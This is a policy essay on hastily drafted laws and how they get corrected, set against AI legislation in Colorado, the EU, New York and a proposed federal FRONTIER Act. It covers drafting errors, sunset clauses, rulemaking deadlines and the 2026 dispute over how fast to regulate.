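### Laws written after a crisis

Legislators are most likely to hurry after a disaster. In May 1991, after a series of dog attacks, the British government promised a ban on dangerous breeds, and the House of Commons debated and passed the bill in one day in June. The Dangerous Dogs Act named four types of dog, including the "pit bull terrier", which no British kennel club recognised as a breed. Courts spent years deciding which dogs were pit bulls. A hospital study published in 1996 found no fall in dog bites two years after the law took effect. In 1997, Parliament gave judges more discretion to spare harmless dogs.

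The most studied example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts that President George W. Bush signed in July 2002, five weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that existing research gave little reason to expect the Act's main rules on company governance to work, and that Congress had hardly considered that research. *SOX after Ten Years*, a 2014 review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan of more than 120 papers, found that financial reports seemed to have become more reliable, though there was only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. The costs had been heavy, especially for small companies, but fell later, partly because regulators rewrote the auditing rules in 2007. The review concluded that research couldn't settle whether the Act had done more good than harm.

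There is no good evidence that laws passed quickly after a crisis generally turn out worse. Much of the research consists of case studies, and scholars have more reason to study a notorious failure than a hurried law that worked.

Having a bill drafted before a disaster probably helps. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is still the basis of American drug regulation. Congress had been debating versions of the bill since 1933, so when it added a requirement after the deaths to show that new drugs were safe, it was amending a bill it already knew well.

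### Three AI laws that needed correcting

Governor Jared Polis signed **Colorado's AI Act** in May 2024 despite his doubts, expecting legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They tried in the spring and summer of 2025 but couldn't agree on the changes, and instead moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

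Haste explains part of this. Polis signed the law first and promised to fix the text later, which gave everybody two years to fight over it. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists. But industry would probably have fought a carefully drafted law too.

The EU had planned to apply its duties for "high-risk" AI from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay came about because the AI Act fixed a start date before the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow existed, and the bodies writing those standards fell behind. Haste is hard to blame, since the EU had debated the Act for three years.

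Legislators added the Act's duties for general-purpose models late, without the impact assessment that the high-risk rules had received, yet those duties began on schedule in August 2025. The Code of Practice that explains them was ready only about three weeks earlier.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and they did so in March 2026. The amendments removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York governors often sign bills this way. It lets legislators correct a law before anyone has to comply with it, but the governor and legislative leaders negotiate the changes privately. As a result, the amended RAISE Act received much less public debate than the original, which had been debated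 for months.

Of the three, only the RAISE Act is about catastrophic risk. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties cover a much wider range of AI, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so mistakes in them affect thousands of businesses. A frontier law covers so few companies that its drafter could consult all of them within a few weeks. But frontier laws share the EU's scheduling problem, because they also rely on methods that hardly exist yet, such as a reliable way to assess whether safeguards are adequate. In both fields, postponing a deadline also means that companies that prepared on time have spent money early, while those that ignored it have learned that they can benefit from doing so.

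### One bill from draft to revision

The FRONTIER Act has had more public scrutiny than most of its rivals. It began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan described to Hendrix as "an opening bid, not a final answer." Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on 4 June 2026 with an article asking for criticism.

The draft had four titles, covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Among other things, it would have made companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Critics responded quickly. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, attacked the draft's limits on state laws, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced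 AI. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

The sponsors then split the package into separate bills. Saxena reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act.

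| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Revision announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 269 pages on four subjects | 74 pages on catastrophic risk | Full text unpublished at the end of November |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Tiers set by revenue and AI spending | No announced change |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | More kinds of incident covered |
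| Outside checks | Every six months | Yearly audit; assessments every six months for the largest | Also covers AI that helps build its successors |
| State laws on AI development | Overridden for three years | New duties barred in three areas, with no end date | Only weaker laws overridden |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No protection against retaliation in the official summary | No announced change |

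Most of these changes are improvements. A bill on one subject is easier to check than one that also deals with layoffs and school lessons, and the shorter reporting deadline suits incidents that unfold in days. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed private assessors, thanked the sponsors for "incorporating substantive improvements from across the field." It also asked for a power to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom has a stake in a bill built on its own idea, but it identified a real weakness, since a developer may be free to decline its assessor's advice.

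The loss of whistleblower protection is a clear step backwards. It may have happened by accident when the draft was divided by committee, because employment law belongs to a different committee from the one that received the FRONTIER Act.

Public comment can also easily get too much credit. The House print of the bill is dated 22 July, two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and a month before the investigators reported, so the sponsors could hardly have used the incident's main lessons. Trahan announced her change on state laws about two weeks after Democrats won the House, so the election may have influenced it too.

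The July text also contains slips that a few more readers would probably have caught. In the U.S. House of Representatives print, the definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but other clauses refer to them by letter. The clause on raising thresholds, for example, cites subsections "(k), (l), (o), and (v) of section 2", which don't exist. Somebody evidently changed the letters to numbers without updating the references, since each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of a definition. For example, (l) corresponds to the twelfth definition, "frontier model". The slip is harmless because a court would easily work this out, but it suggests that the text was drafted quickly.

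A mistake in the definition of "affiliate" could matter more, because the size tiers count affiliates' revenue and spending. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on AI and a subsidiary that it owns directly spends another $600 million. Together they exceed the billion-dollar threshold for a large developer. But read literally, the definition excludes the subsidiary because there is no intermediary, so the developer stays in the lowest tier. SB 53 avoids the problem by covering control "directly or indirectly".

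### Devices for correcting a law

Legislators can't find every mistake in advance, and some rules that are right today will be wrong in three years. Expiry dates, regulations, reviews, staggered start dates and references to outside standards can make laws easier to correct, although each can fail.

#### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Broadband Breakfast reported that under the June draft, both the duties on developers and the limits on state laws would have expired after three years. Trahan called the expiry date a "forcing function". She wanted to avoid repeating Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, because she thought Congress never had to evaluate it seriously. Giving both parts the same expiry date was clever, because companies would have wanted to renew the limits on states,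 and safety advocates the duties on developers.

A sunset clause fails if renewal becomes a formality. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

A useful law on frontier AI could also lapse by accident, as the federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists did in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote before the deadline.

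Three years may be too short to learn much. Suppose the July bill had kept the June draft's expiry date and become law on 1 January 2027:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | Regulations due |
| 1 January 2028 | Developers must have frameworks and have hired auditors; first assessor gets a licence (assumed) |
| 1 January 2029 | Duty to undergo adequacy assessments begins |
| 1 July 2029 | First assessment reports due |
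| 1 January 2030 | The law expires |

Congress would have had six months to read the first reports, decide whether the system worked and pass a new law. It could avoid such a short window by counting the three years from when the last duty begins.

But three years can seem far too long to a state official waiting to act. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith links Fiefia's complaint to the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft. The July version's limits on states were narrower but had no end date, so in that respect it would have been worse for him.

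#### Regulations with deadlines

An agency can correct its own regulations, as regulators did with the auditing rules under Sarbanes-Oxley. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing system for assessors, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

That deadline may only move the haste from Congress to the agency. The post of Under Secretary doesn't exist yet, and whoever fills it would have to publish proposed rules, then invite and consider public comments. If the public gets 60 days to comment, 120 days remain for everything else. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average to complete.

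The effect of late rules depends on how the statute is drafted. The FRONTIER Act's duty to publish a framework starts after a year with or without the regulations, so late rules would leave the frameworks with no minimum requirements. Its adequacy assessments can't start until the Under Secretary has licensed an assessor, so late rules would postpone them indefinitely. The first arrangement is safer because the agency can't cancel the duty by doing nothing.

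An agency also needs a clear grant of power. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a vague statute. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Under Secretary specify what counts as a "substantial modification", but its rulemaking section doesn't mention "loss of control", an undefined term that determines when many incident reports are due.

#### Periodic review

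The Under Secretary would review the framework requirements every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. Such reviews can fail because the official is judging her own work and because no one has to act on the findings. The threshold review also can't lead to lower thresholds. California's Department of Technology only makes recommendations, which legislators can ignore.

Reviews work better when someone outside the agency also learns from failures. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus, which is too new to judge, plans to look into the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response.

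#### Phased start dates

Staggered dates give companies time to prepare and legislators time to notice mistakes before the mistakes do damage. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A company that becomes a large developer after that gets only 90 days, which is harsh on newcomers, who are least likely to have a compliance department.

The European postponement shows the risk of fixing dates too early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards were ready, with a latest possible date for each group. That would have suited a law that depends on standards others have yet to finish, though it could have let the people writing them delay the law. The final text set fixed dates instead.

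#### References to outside standards

A statute can require companies to follow good practice as it develops. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". The bill also leaves assessors' test methods out of its text. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work."

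But a legal standard that refers to good practice is only as demanding as that practice. The few companies that train frontier models largely decide what is "widely accepted" among them, so they could keep a costly safeguard out of the standard by not adopting it. Official minimum requirements would partly prevent this, provided the Under Secretary writes them independently of the industry.

### The dispute over speed in 2026

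In March 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, urged Congress to "move at the speed that victory demands" and pass a single national framework, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. By September he was more concerned about moving too fast. NDTV's *US Lawmakers Agree AI Needs Regulation, Differ On How To Do It* quotes him as saying, "We're not going to rush in", and that lawmakers first had to understand the issue and work with the companies. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying of any eventual action by Congress, "It's got to be done right." *'I hope it's voluntary'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 29 September, hours before the White House meeting with AI leaders, he told CNBC he hoped the guardrails would be voluntary.

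His strongest reason is China. If an American law held developers back for a year and Chinese developers overtook them, repealing the law wouldn't restore the lead, so the mistake couldn't be corrected. But he made this argument against "some sort of emergency moratorium", in an interview described in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. It is much weaker against incident reports and audits, which needn't stop anyone from training a model. It has some force against the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models, especially if officials used that power carelessly.

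OpenAI took the other side that month. It called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported, and argued for action over perfection. The best reason for that view is that some mistakes come to light only when a law is applied to a real case. The Hugging Face break-in exposed one in SB 53's definition of an incident. If California had waited for a perfect text, it would have had no incident reports and no law to correct.

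OpenAI also has an interest in a federal law, since it can easily afford to comply and the law might replace state laws that it finds less convenient. An imperfect law is acceptable only if somebody can correct it, and the original FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws would have made correction harder.

Johnson was right that the bill wasn't ready, as the "affiliate" definition shows. But by mid-September the bill had been public for seven weeks, and the committee that could have held a hearing, which his own party controlled, had not held one. More weeks without a hearing would not have improved the text.

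Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, accused Johnson of moving too slowly and called for decisive action. He is set to become Speaker in January 2027 and will then have a large say in the timetable. When ABC asked him in September which restrictions he would support, he gave no details.
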